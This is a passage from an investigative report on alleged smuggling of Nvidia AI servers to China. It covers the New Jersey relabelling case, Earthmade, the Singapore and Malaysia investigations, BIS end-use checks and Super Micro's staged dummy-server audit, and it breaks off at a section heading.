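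After Atlanta, Hsu used a network of warehouses around New York. Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in Brooklyn, is accused of organising the work on the boards there. O'Neill alleges that Gong hired workers, whom the group called engineers, to cover the Nvidia labels with labels for a brand called SANDKYAN. O'Neill searched for a company or brand of that name and found none. One worker told agents that he had done four or five such jobs and suspected "it was not a good thing".

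The papers from this stage range from incomplete to false:

- **Warehouse orders.** They listed the number of pallets, their weight and their dimensions, but not the contents. Nothing in them had to be untrue.
- **Export filings.** From 12 March to at least 13 May 2025, a New York shipping company described the goods as adapters needing no licence and left the ECCN blank. It gave the final destination as an air freight building near Toronto's airport.
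- **The exporter.** The filings for Canada listed a Colorado company. Its address was a co-working space where nobody knew of it, and agents found no valid bank account.
- **A bill of lading from March.** It covered three pallets of "adapter groups" for a Hong Kong logistics company, which agents believe really was the customer. Someone searching for Nvidia goods would have missed this shipment, and someone searching for the consignee would have found it.

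An invoice on one pallet showed an Australian company buying 100 H200s for use in Australia. It was one of only three documents that agents found with the goods.

Agents found the warehouse through a tip, not through any of these papers. On 10 May 2025 they received information that Nvidia chips bound for China were stored in New Jersey, and the same day they interviewed a representative of the logistics company that leased the building. It isn't certain that the representative was the original informant. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that a person had reported it "out of the goodness of their heart". Two days after the tip, an undercover agent asked a worker in Mandarin why he was changing the labels, and the worker said it was for "export purposes".

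Agents also searched the Automated Export System for the shipping company's past filings. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), the statement of another BIS agent, dates that search to May. The search found filings from as late as at least May 13, so the tip probably came first. The suspicious entries had been in a government database for two months. Once agents knew which company to look up, the blank ECCN and the repeated adapters looked like signs of diversion. Before that, they were a few lines among the filings of everyone who exports cheap computer parts, some of whom may make similar mistakes on the form.

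Agents removed the goods on 13 May, and the owners thought the undercover agent had stolen them. One owner offered him $1 million to return the goods, provided the owners' own people could check the boxes first. Fox alleges that Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, organised six inspectors and agreed to keep them from mentioning China. The inspectors came on 27 May while undercover agents watched, and the money arrived in an account the government had set up. When three trucks came for the cargo the next morning, BIS openly detained it.

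The inspection left an unusual record, a list that the alleged smugglers made for their own use. It can be set beside the government's list of the same cargo. The pairing in this table is by quantity:

| Inspectors' list | BIS's list |
|---|---|
| 91 H200 boards | 91 H200 boards, eight chips each |
| 43 A100 modules | 20 A100 boards and 23 Nvidia boards of unknown model |
| 2 whole servers and 29 motherboards | 31 Super Micro servers |
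| 14 cards | 14 boxes of "10 units H200" |

The numbers match line by line, which suggests that the 23 unidentified boards also carried A100s. BIS had those boards in storage but could not identify their model because someone had altered the labels. The last line is a bigger problem for counting chips, because it could mean 14 items or 140. The H200 boards alone held 728 chips, and BIS valued the whole cargo at about $30.3 million.

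The evidence against Yuan depends heavily on messages and on an employee of his company who cooperated with investigators. After BIS detained the cargo, a member of one group chat wrote "dissolve this group chat. Delete everyone", but Fox quotes the chat at length. Fox also describes a separate batch of Nvidia chips that was stored at Yuan's company and did leave the country. The agents' list is therefore a good count of what was in one warehouse, but it doesn't cover the whole scheme.

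The published records also don't identify who would have used the chips. Court documents filed in early 2026 named Fortune Global, a logistics company. The Wire China then found that Fortune Global's website was registered with an email address belonging to Shengda, a data-centre logistics firm in Shenzhen, and that one of Fortune Global's suppliers had called it a Shengda subsidiary. Both facts were public, but a reporter would have had no reason to look for them before the court documents named the company.

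Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty. On the day the Justice Department announced the case, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. In early June 2026, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to give the defence internal White House communications about that change in policy and indicated he would dismiss the case if they refused, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported on 16 June that Hoyt had withdrawn the order and postponed the trial.

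Those orders were about what the defence could see. EconoTimes also reports a decision excluding key evidence in one of five US chip prosecutions, but it doesn't identify the case, so there is no good basis for attributing the decision to the Houston case or either of the Los Angeles cases.

### Earthmade: a truthful packing list

Greg Lui owned Earthmade Computer, a technology company in City of Industry, California. A grand jury indicted him on 29 September 2026 for smuggling, conspiracy to break the export rules and conspiracy to launder money, and agents arrested him on 1 October. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he bought servers worth more than $300 million in 2023 and 2024 and smuggled them to China through countries including Malaysia and Singapore.

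A shipping document can be accurate and still reveal little. According to IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026), Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers from a US manufacturer in January 2024 for about $7.6 million. They travelled from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur with a packing list indicating that they contained controlled GPUs that could not go to China without a licence. The list described the goods correctly, and the flight or ship was in fact going to Kuala Lumpur, so an inspector who compared the crates' contents with the list would have found no discrepancy.

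The false documents were the ones Lui and others allegedly gave to US manufacturers, which listed acceptable end users and destinations. Hsu admitted telling Lenovo the same kind of lie. In Lui's case, though, the goods did not need to be disguised, because the scheme depended on what the manufacturer believed about the buyer.

Payment records would have been less helpful than in the ALX case. From January to October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies based in Malaysia. Comparing only the payers' country with the declared destination would have shown no mismatch. A more careful reviewer might have asked why shipping companies were paying for the servers, since they normally charge to move goods that someone else has bought.

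In March 2024 an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official by email that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China. If prosecutors have described the email correctly, someone outside the deal knew about the diversion within about two months of the order, and Lui was indicted two and a half years later. It isn't clear from published accounts of the indictment why the official received the email, what the official did with it or when US investigators obtained it. The email is the strongest known evidence about this shipment, but it may not have started the case.

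The quantity is uncertain too. The 27 servers cost about $281,000 each. If the rest cost the same, $300 million would have bought some 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 chips at eight per server. But newer servers cost much more than old ones, and prosecutors have not published a chip model for the whole group or named the manufacturer. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, noticed that Earthmade's website mostly offered servers based on Super Micro's. That is a reason to ask Super Micro about the servers in this case, but it doesn't prove that Super Micro made them.

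An FBI official went further than the other public statements, saying that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. IANS notes that nobody has proved this in court and, in its account of the indictment, mentions only a "China-based buyer" for the 27 servers. John Eisenberg, the Justice Department's national security chief, also referred to dummy servers set up to mislead inspectors. Prosecutors make a similar allegation, along with one about unmarked boxes, in the separate Super Micro case.

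### Trackers hidden in selected shipments

In all three cases, it was hard to determine where the goods went after the address on the export papers. Location trackers give US authorities a more direct way to find out. Reuters reported in August 2025 that authorities had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to be diverted to China. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that the practice was limited to selected shipments under investigation. People in the server trade described trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro machines, usually in the packaging. One 2024 shipment also had trackers inside the servers. US agents had used the same method for decades on other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts.

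A tracker provides excellent evidence about where a single crate went. One on the 27 Earthmade servers could have followed them out of Kuala Lumpur whatever destination the new waybill listed, and agents would not have needed anyone's email to learn about the move. Timestamped location data can also help prosecutors show that a declared destination was false. But if the tracker is in the packaging and workers unpack the servers in a warehouse, as they allegedly did in New Jersey, it may stay behind with the packaging. Even a tracker that arrives in Shenzhen with the server does not show who bought the machine or who is using it.

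The method also takes a lot of work for each crate. Agents have to learn of a shipment before it leaves, get any legal approval they need, reach the goods without alerting the buyer, and then follow a battery-powered device that may sit in a warehouse for weeks. For servers shipped straight from Taiwan to Southeast Asia, US agents would also need help from a foreign government or the server maker. People involved in diverting servers told Reuters that they check shipments for trackers.

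Authorities could estimate how common diversion is by tracking a random sample of shipments. If they followed 300 to their final users and found no diversion, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all shipments were being diverted. That would still be a large operation, and it would only work if smugglers failed to find the tracking devices. Agents chose the shipments in the Reuters report, by contrast, because they already suspected the buyers, so even if every one had ended up in China, that wouldn't show what share of all AI servers ends up there.

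## What Singapore and Malaysia recorded as transit countries

In the ALX and Earthmade cases, the last address in the US export papers was in Singapore or Malaysia. Tracing the shipments further requires records from those two countries. Both governments have opened investigations, but by the end of November 2026 neither had publicly established where the servers in its own case ended up.

### Offices in Singapore, data centres in Johor

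Singapore is a convenient place to buy servers for use elsewhere. Many multinationals have their Asian headquarters there, and its port and airport handle a huge amount of cargo bound for other countries. A company can sign the contract and pay the invoice in Singapore for servers that will run in Malaysia or Indonesia. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore are transshipped, according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026).

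AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) recalled that in February 2025 Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade, had described these sales differently. He said that all but a small share involved no physical shipment into Singapore. The difference matters for tracing because customs may have a record of a server transshipped through Singapore's port or airport, whereas the invoice is the only record in Singapore of a server that was invoiced there but flown straight from Taiwan to Malaysia.

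Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, has the land and electricity that Singapore lacks. Developers began building there in earnest after Singapore paused approvals for new data centres in 2019. Across Malaysia, data-centre investment rose from RM1.25 billion (0.4% of all approved investment) in 2021 to RM95.8 billion (43.9%) in the first half of 2026 (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Malaysia's data centres now have about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, and people in the industry estimate that half of it serves Chinese customers.

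This boom gives a buyer a believable reason to send AI servers to Malaysia and makes a diverted batch hard to notice. A thousand H100 servers would use less than 1% of the country's capacity, so their arrival or departure wouldn't show up in national power figures.

### What the two countries could require

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act requires permits for goods on control lists agreed by groups of countries, and for anything the exporter knows is meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The United States set its limits on AI chips unilaterally. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the government repeated that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. But it expects companies to take those controls into account, and it objects when they use a Singapore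 address to get around them "through fraud or dishonest practices".

A company that truthfully declared a shipment of H100 servers to China would therefore probably have broken US law but not Singapore's. If it declared Malaysia as the destination while planning to send the servers to China, it could have broken both US and Singaporean law. Singapore's officers could investigate whether a declaration was true, but they had no duty to ask for a US licence.

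Malaysia had a similar gap until 14 July 2025, when its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance AI chips of US origin would need a permit, with immediate effect. The ministry relied on a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The clause covers goods that aren't on Malaysia's own control list and requires companies to give at least 30 days' notice if they know or suspect that someone will misuse the goods.

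The permit rule covers chips leaving Malaysia or passing through it. Teoh reports that importing AI chips requires no licence, and that Malaysian regulations don't require data centres to disclose their end users. Nvidia sets stricter terms than the government, requiring its cloud partners in Malaysia to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer.

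### The Aperia case

Singapore's fraud case began with an anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia. On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and seized paper and electronic records. Police were investigating 22 people and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Prosecutors charged three men on 27 February.

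Two of the three men, Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, were the chief executive and head of sales of the Aperia group, a set of Singapore technology companies. The third, a Chinese national called Li Ming, allegedly controlled a separate company called Luxuriate Your Life. At a hearing on 13 March, prosecutors said the case involved transactions worth US$390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* reported that investigators had by then seized 42 phones and computers and asked banks for statements to trace the money.

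K. Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, told reporters on 3 March that Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which had then sent them to Malaysia. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), he could not say for certain whether the servers had stayed there, and he had no precise number of servers. Asked about Nvidia, he said only that officials "assessed that the servers may contain Nvidia chips".

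In April 2026 prosecutors charged Jenny Lim, Aperia's chief financial officer, with conspiring to defraud Dell. In July they brought more charges and named Asus as a third supplier. They also charged companies for the first time: three from the Aperia group, and Luxuriate Your Life. On 13 November they charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, along with Superphi and NJ Global Financial, two companies where he was a senior officer.

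| Accused | Alleged conduct | Main charges | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, Woon, Lim and three Aperia companies | Told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user | Fraud; for the three individuals, also money laundering | November 2023 to February 2025 |
| Li and Luxuriate Your Life | Told Super Micro that the company would keep the servers and lease them out | Fraud; for Li, also fraudulent trading | November 2023 |
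| Shi, Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Acquired 917 servers from Aperia International | Money laundering | May 2024 to February 2025 |

Li is accused of telling Super Micro that he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life, when police say he controlled it. He also faces one charge of helping someone access another company's bank account without authority and one of helping a company director neglect his duties. Reporter World's *Nvidia chip network* (2026) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Li played a key role in Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Nvidia later blocked, but none of the charges against him is about Megaspeed.

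Police have traced the money much further than the servers. They allege that Wei bought a bungalow for about S$55 million, including about S$38 million from the fraud, and they have barred him from selling it. Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) gives these figures and lists smaller sums that the three executives allegedly received in their personal accounts. The house and bank accounts are in Singapore, where police can search for them, but the servers are outside the country.

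### How the 917 servers fit in

The charges against Shi depend on the earlier ones, and would be much harder to prove if a court found that Aperia International didn't defraud its suppliers. Prosecutors say Aperia obtained servers by lying to suppliers, which would make the servers the proceeds of a crime. Superphi and NJ Global then bought 917 of them in 41 transactions. Police say the two buyers had reasonable grounds to believe the machines came from fraud. Singapore's law on the benefits of crime treats such purchases as money laundering, even though the alleged benefits are computers.

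The November charges also support the earlier ones. Aperia could not have been the end user of servers it sold to someone else, so 41 sales would be strong evidence that what it told suppliers about those machines was false. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) lists 35 counts for NJ Global and six for Superphi, which suggests one count for each purchase and an average of about 22 servers per purchase.

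Prosecutors gave the US$390 million figure 20 months before they announced the number of servers, so dividing it by 917 doesn't give a reliable price per server. The figure covered the case as it stood in March 2025, including the charge against Li, whose company had nothing to do with Shi's alleged purchases. *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case* (Boult, 2026) values the 917 servers at more than US$100 million, or at least $109,000 each. At the price in the Earthmade case, about $281,000, they would have cost roughly $258 million. The US$390 million probably covers some of the 917 servers, but nobody has published how many, so adding their value to it could count the same machines twice.

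The number of chips is even less certain, because the published charges don't specify a chip model, and Dell, Super Micro and Asus all sell many servers without AI chips. If every server held eight AI chips, 917 servers would hold 7,336.

### Why the charge is fraud

Prosecutors in Singapore can charge someone with lying to a seller but not with breaking a US licence rule, and sending a server from Singapore to Malaysia was not a crime in itself. The fraud provision they chose, Section 424B of the Penal Code, carries up to 20 years in prison. The alleged victims are the suppliers. According to The Edge Singapore, prosecutors haven't accused Nvidia, Dell, Super Micro or Asus of any wrongdoing.

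The charge also suits the available evidence. Prosecutors have to show what the accused told the supplier, that it was false, and that the accused were dishonest. They don't have to find where the servers ended up. The supplier has the end-user statement, and Aperia's own files should show whether it resold the servers.

A charge about the final destination would be much harder to prove. In March 2025 Shanmugam suggested that customs documents might contain false statements about the servers' destination, and that Singapore's own agencies might have been defrauded. To prove this, prosecutors would have to show that the servers left Malaysia and that someone in Singapore had planned it. The fraud charges police have described since then concern what suppliers were told about the buyer and end user. The separate Megaspeed investigation depends on whether servers left Malaysia, and in February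 2026 police concluded that they had too little evidence to establish that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations.

Even if the prosecution wins on every charge, the destination might remain unknown, because a court could find that Aperia lied about being the end user without deciding who the end user was.

The alleged false statements began in November 2023, about 15 months before the first charges. The dates of the first shipment and the tip haven't been published. According to a report in The Information, Nvidia asked Dell and Super Micro in December 2024 to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought, which may have been a chance to notice a problem before the charges. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) mentioned that report five days after the raids. Whoever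 sent the tip may have known about the checks, but there is no public evidence that they did.

Shi and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027. The Ministry of Home Affairs' summary of the investigation on 12 November 2026 listed charges but no convictions, so all of this is still alleged.

### Malaysia's search for chips that may have left

Malaysian police opened their own investigation in April 2025. Home Minister Saifuddin Nasution Ismail said they did so immediately after US allegations that buyers were illicitly obtaining AI chips and diverting them through Malaysia. The police are investigating whether Malaysia served as a transit hub and whether local companies acted as fronts. The trade ministry leads the work, which also involves the central bank, the tax authority, the communications regulator and customs, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged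 Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026).

The investigation was 19 months old when Saifuddin described this on 14 November 2026. He called it very complex and announced no charges. On 13 November, the trade ministry had said it was still working with customs to find out whether any chips brought into Malaysia had left again and, if so, whether lawfully. On 19 November, a deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that Malaysia would review both chips imported into the country and chips routed through it (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

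The investigation may be taking so long because police are waiting for bank records from abroad. They may also know more than ministers can say in public. But whether a particular batch of servers has left the country is a fairly basic question, and a government with a register of AI chips could have answered it quickly.

Tracing AI servers through a transit country requires knowing how many arrived, how many left with permission, and how many are still there. Suppose 1,000 arrived, permits cover 100 departures, and inspectors find 850 in data centres. Then 50 are missing, and someone has to explain whether their owners scrapped them, stored them or smuggled them out.

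Malaysia should have a good record of lawful departures, but only since July 2025. Its import declarations don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones, and it has no general list of installed machines. Johari's request to Washington on 1 December for the names of Nvidia's customers is consistent with these gaps, since he was asking for help with the first number.

The permit rule took effect after many of the shipments in the known cases. Aperia's alleged sales to Superphi and NJ Global, for example, ended in February 2025. If those servers passed through Malaysia before mid-July, they would not have needed a permit and would not appear in the permit files. Shipments by a smuggler who ignored the rule later would not appear there either. The lack of a permit record is therefore weak evidence that chips stayed in Malaysia.

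Customs could still search for old export declarations with suspiciously high values, or match serial numbers on import and export papers if the papers list them. Both methods take time, and they fail if the exporter described the goods falsely, as the New York shipping company allegedly did with its "adapters".

### What the three governments told each other

By 3 March 2025, Singapore had already asked the United States for information because the suppliers had US links, and Malaysia because the servers had gone there. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," Shanmugam said.

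He also said that no government had prompted the investigation. The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that Commerce had opened an investigation into one of the same companies, Megaspeed, in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. Singapore's police opened theirs in February 2025. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, Singapore first learned of the US interest on 24 June 2025, when BIS agents came to carry out an end-use check, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter declared. Singaporean officials took part, and police interviewed the chief executive the same day.

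For about four months, the friendly governments of Singapore and the US were investigating the same company, apparently without Singapore knowing about the US investigation. Investigators often have good reasons for secrecy, since a leak can ruin a case. Here it meant that nobody could compare Singapore's local company records with what US officials suspected.

The most serious disagreement is about Super Micro. Singapore's police wanted the company's records of servers it had supplied, but the ministry says Super Micro provided only limited cooperation. On 7 July 2025, police and prosecutors asked US authorities to help secure the company's cooperation. They have repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times since September 2025. On 12 November 2026, the ministry said it had still received only limited information or assistance about the company.

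The US government has not directly answered the complaint in public. Garekar (2026) asked three US agencies about it for *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. The State Department had nothing to add, the FBI did not respond, and the Justice Department referred her to its March announcement about the arrest of Super Micro's co-founder in a separate smuggling case. The joint statement, issued two days after her article, described the June 2025 check as a joint effort with Singapore and did not mention Super Micro or Singapore's requests.

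The reference to the March arrests may partly explain this. US prosecutors were building their own case around Super Micro's servers and might have been reluctant to hand over evidence before a trial. That is a guess, and it wouldn't explain why they couldn't give Singapore that reason.

Singapore's and Malaysia's accounts are also hard to reconcile. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked Malaysia for information about the servers. On 13 November 2026, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States. Anwar was answering a question about Megaspeed, so he may have meant only that company. Singapore's police may also have asked informally. Twenty months after Singapore's first request, Malaysia still had not said publicly where the servers went.

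### Did they act on what they knew?

Both governments argue that they acted on the information they had. Singapore's argument is fairly strong. Its officers followed up an anonymous tip with raids and charges, kept adding defendants for almost two years, and asked the right countries for the missing records. Shanmugam argued that Singapore already had adequate laws and that no country could police an international chain of sales alone. None of the six other people under investigation in the Megaspeed case has been in Singapore since that investigation began, which limits what police there can do even with better evidence.

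Singapore's weakness was that it relied on someone coming forward. The alleged fraud ran for more than a year, and nothing in the official accounts suggests that customs noticed it first. An export declaration for servers going to Malaysia looked ordinary. Even the supplier's end-user statement wouldn't necessarily have contradicted it, because Aperia could have been planning to run its own machines in Johor. The clearest contradiction was in the resale invoices, which customs had no routine reason to see.

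Malaysian police began an investigation soon after the allegations, and a permit rule followed three months later. Ministers' statements have been less consistent. On 10 November 2026 Johari said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later his ministry stressed that it had not cleared either company, and that visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant were routine monitoring. Police can run a broad inquiry without a case against one company, but authorities that wait for a foreign request are unlikely to find cargo that has already left the country.

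In the Earthmade case, a Malaysian official also allegedly received an email 13 months before the police investigation began. This doesn't show that the wider government knew about the email, and the official may not have understood why it mattered.

Since November, Malaysia has had a lot to lose whether or not it looks closely at the chip trade. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled while lenders waited for Washington to clarify its rules. One executive said no one would lend to a company once the United States started investigating it.

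Singapore has moved closer to the United States on enforcing chip controls. In mid-November Prime Minister Wong said his government could help US officials check how AI chips are used in Singapore (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). A week later he said the two countries were working to set up a mechanism to help enforce US chip controls (The Star, 2026, *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). Inspections inside Singapore would do little about servers that only pass through it. To trace those servers, US agents would need Singapore's shipping and resale records, Singapore's police would need the suppliers' serial numbers, and someone in Malaysia would have to check which machines had arrived and stayed.

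## Counting servers on site: the Super Micro case

Servers that a buyer has sent on to China will be missing from the site where the buyer was supposed to run them, so anyone with access to the site can check by counting. BIS sends officers abroad to do this, and server makers audit some of their own customers. In 2025, Super Micro's auditors and then a BIS officer checked the same customer in Southeast Asia. Federal prosecutors in New York allege that imitation servers had been set out for both visits.

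### How an end-use check works

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-licence check, an officer finds out whether a foreign buyer is genuine before BIS decides on a licence. In a post-shipment verification, an officer looks for the goods after delivery. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026), which audits BIS, says that for each verification, compliance specialists search shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for shipments, customers or destinations that look risky, and export control officers then make the visit.

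Because US officers need consent to enter a warehouse abroad, the company usually gets notice. Host officials sometimes come along, as Singapore's did when BIS agents visited Megaspeed in June 2025. BIS can punish companies that delay. According to Kurland (2024), then a senior enforcement official at the bureau, it put 31 parties in China on its Unverified List in 2023 for failing to schedule checks in time. Being listed makes US goods harder to obtain, but that penalty doesn't stop a company from agreeing promptly and using the notice to prepare.

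On site, the officer checks the machines against a list of what the exporter shipped, which ideally gives the model and serial number of each one. The officer can read every label if there are ten servers, but may be tempted to read only a few dozen and count the rest if there are a thousand. The officer then reports back, and BIS rates how well the end user has complied. A bad result can lead to a refused licence, a place on a restricted list or a criminal investigation.

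A company audit follows much the same steps, except that the auditor's access depends on the sales contract or on the customer's wish to keep buying. If the customer refuses, the server maker can withhold the next delivery, which may worry the customer more than a letter from the US government would. But the auditor works for a company that earns money from the sale.

### How many checks BIS can make

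BIS officers made more than 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, according to an amendment drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). The amendment lists only 11 export control officers abroad in 2025. If those 11 made all the checks, each made about 127 a year, or one every two working days, often in several countries. The checks covered everything BIS controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts, as well as chips.

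Axios (2025) reported that BIS had 12 export control officers in June 2025, when its head, Jeffrey Kessler, wanted to raise the number to 30. A year later, in *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told a House committee that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and asked to raise the number to 65. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe this as a request for 40 more export control officers, so the 25 are probably export control officers too, though Kessler may have included funded posts that were still empty. The 2025 budget in the table comes from *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, testimony by the bureau's enforcement chief (Peters, 2026).

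| BIS enforcement | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | – | 299 | 669 |
| Officers abroad | 11 or 12 | 25 | 65 |

At the 2024 pace, 65 officers would make about 8,300 checks a year. BIS handled more than 45,000 licence applications in 2024, and the November 2026 rule should add more from Southeast Asia. Even if the full request were granted, BIS could visit only a small share of shipments, so choosing them well would matter a lot.

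In May 2026 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covered exports to Russia and Belarus, reported weaknesses in how BIS picked high-risk shipments, documented its checks and rated the results. BIS agreed with four of the six recommendations. In June the office's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), which covered China and Hong Kong, concluded that BIS had not taken adequate action to enforce its controls there. Neither audit was about AI servers in Southeast Asia, and the first looked at fiscal years 2022 and 2023, before the largest known cases. But BIS probably has some of the same trouble picking and recording checks outside Russian trade. Kessler told the committee that enforcement officials had more cases and leads "than they can handle".

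### A customer that bought $2.5 billion worth of servers

The New York case is against three people linked to Super Micro, but not against the company itself. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". A grand jury indicted all three, and the court unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026. Each faced three conspiracy charges: to violate the export control law, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the government.

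*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call only Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan, then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To get the sales approved inside Super Micro, the defendants and Company-1 allegedly prepared false documents that presented Company-1 as the end user.

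An export filing for the first leg would have described a transfer between two sites of the same American company. The buyer's name would have appeared in Super Micro's sales files and the papers for the second leg, which are not public.

Company-1's purchases from Super Micro grew quickly. It was Super Micro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million in purchases, according to the indictment as reported in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026). Prosecutors put its purchases across 2024 and 2025 at about $2.5 billion.

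The group seems to have sped up partly because of the AI Diffusion Rule. In January 2025, after BIS issued the rule, Liaw allegedly texted a Company-1 executive that they needed to speed up orders before 13 May, which he took to be the deadline. Prosecutors say that from late April to mid-May the group diverted at least $510 million worth of servers, about a fifth of everything Company-1 bought in two years. The government never enforced the rule, so the deadline turned out not to matter.

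The participants also followed news of other smuggling cases. In March 2025 the executive sent Liaw an article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." In August a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department press release about further arrests, possibly the ALX arrests made that month. Liaw allegedly replied with crying emojis and continued to take part.

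In their announcement, prosecutors give $2.5 billion as the value of everything Company-1 bought, though press reports often give it as the value of the smuggled goods. The prosecutors say that "massive quantities" went to China, but the only amount they specify is the $510 million.

Nobody has published the number of servers either. In the Justice Department's Washington announcement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers". The New York version of the same statement has "significant quantities" instead. The change makes sense, because $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers, or about 14,500 chips, at the roughly $281,000 a server that Lui allegedly paid in the Earthmade case. Newer servers cost more, but the total would be under a thousand only if they averaged more than $510,000 each.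 The equipment included H100, H200 and B200 chips, and no published breakdown shows how many of each.

### August 2025: 2,107 units in three warehouses

Super Micro's compliance staff had doubts about this customer, and as the orders grew they put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the machines, much as defendants in the Keelung case allegedly used a fictitious lease. For the first audit, in late 2024, he allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Super Micro's staff.

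A stricter audit followed in August 2025. Prosecutors say that the real servers had gone to China by then and that the defendants filled Company-1's warehouses with dummies, non-working copies of Super Micro's machines. Sun allegedly wrote that the job would take about 100 people plus forklift operators, with meals and a shuttle bus to their hotel.

One of the auditors was "off-site enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense, and Sun allegedly supplied photos and videos of the staged servers, according to KION. An auditor who works from pictures sees only the machines the photographer chose and can't open them or plug them in.

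Sun then texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and allegedly placed new orders within days.

EconoTimes describes the figure of 2,107 as the compliance team's count, but according to Gerut it reached the indictment through a message from Sun, whom prosecutors accuse of rigging the audit. Prosecutors speak of "thousands" of dummies across the scheme, while Gerut writes of "hundreds" for this audit. Some of the 2,107 may therefore have been real servers or other equipment, but either way the figure isn't a count of smuggled machines.

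The result would also have been odd for an honest customer. At $281,000 each, 2,107 servers would be worth about $592 million, less than a quarter of what Company-1 bought over the two years. Some of the remaining purchases may have come after August, and some servers could have been running in a data centre, but an auditor with Super Micro's delivery records could have added up what Company-1 had received and asked to see the rest. The auditor could also have asked why a company that wanted its orders rushed was keeping servers in boxes, since AI servers lose value quickly and earn nothing in a warehouse.

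The auditors could also have checked the false leases by telephoning the landlords named in them. Running 2,107 eight-chip servers takes roughly 20 to 30 megawatts before cooling, depending on the model, and very few landlords have that much power to spare.

### December 2025: a hair dryer before the inspection

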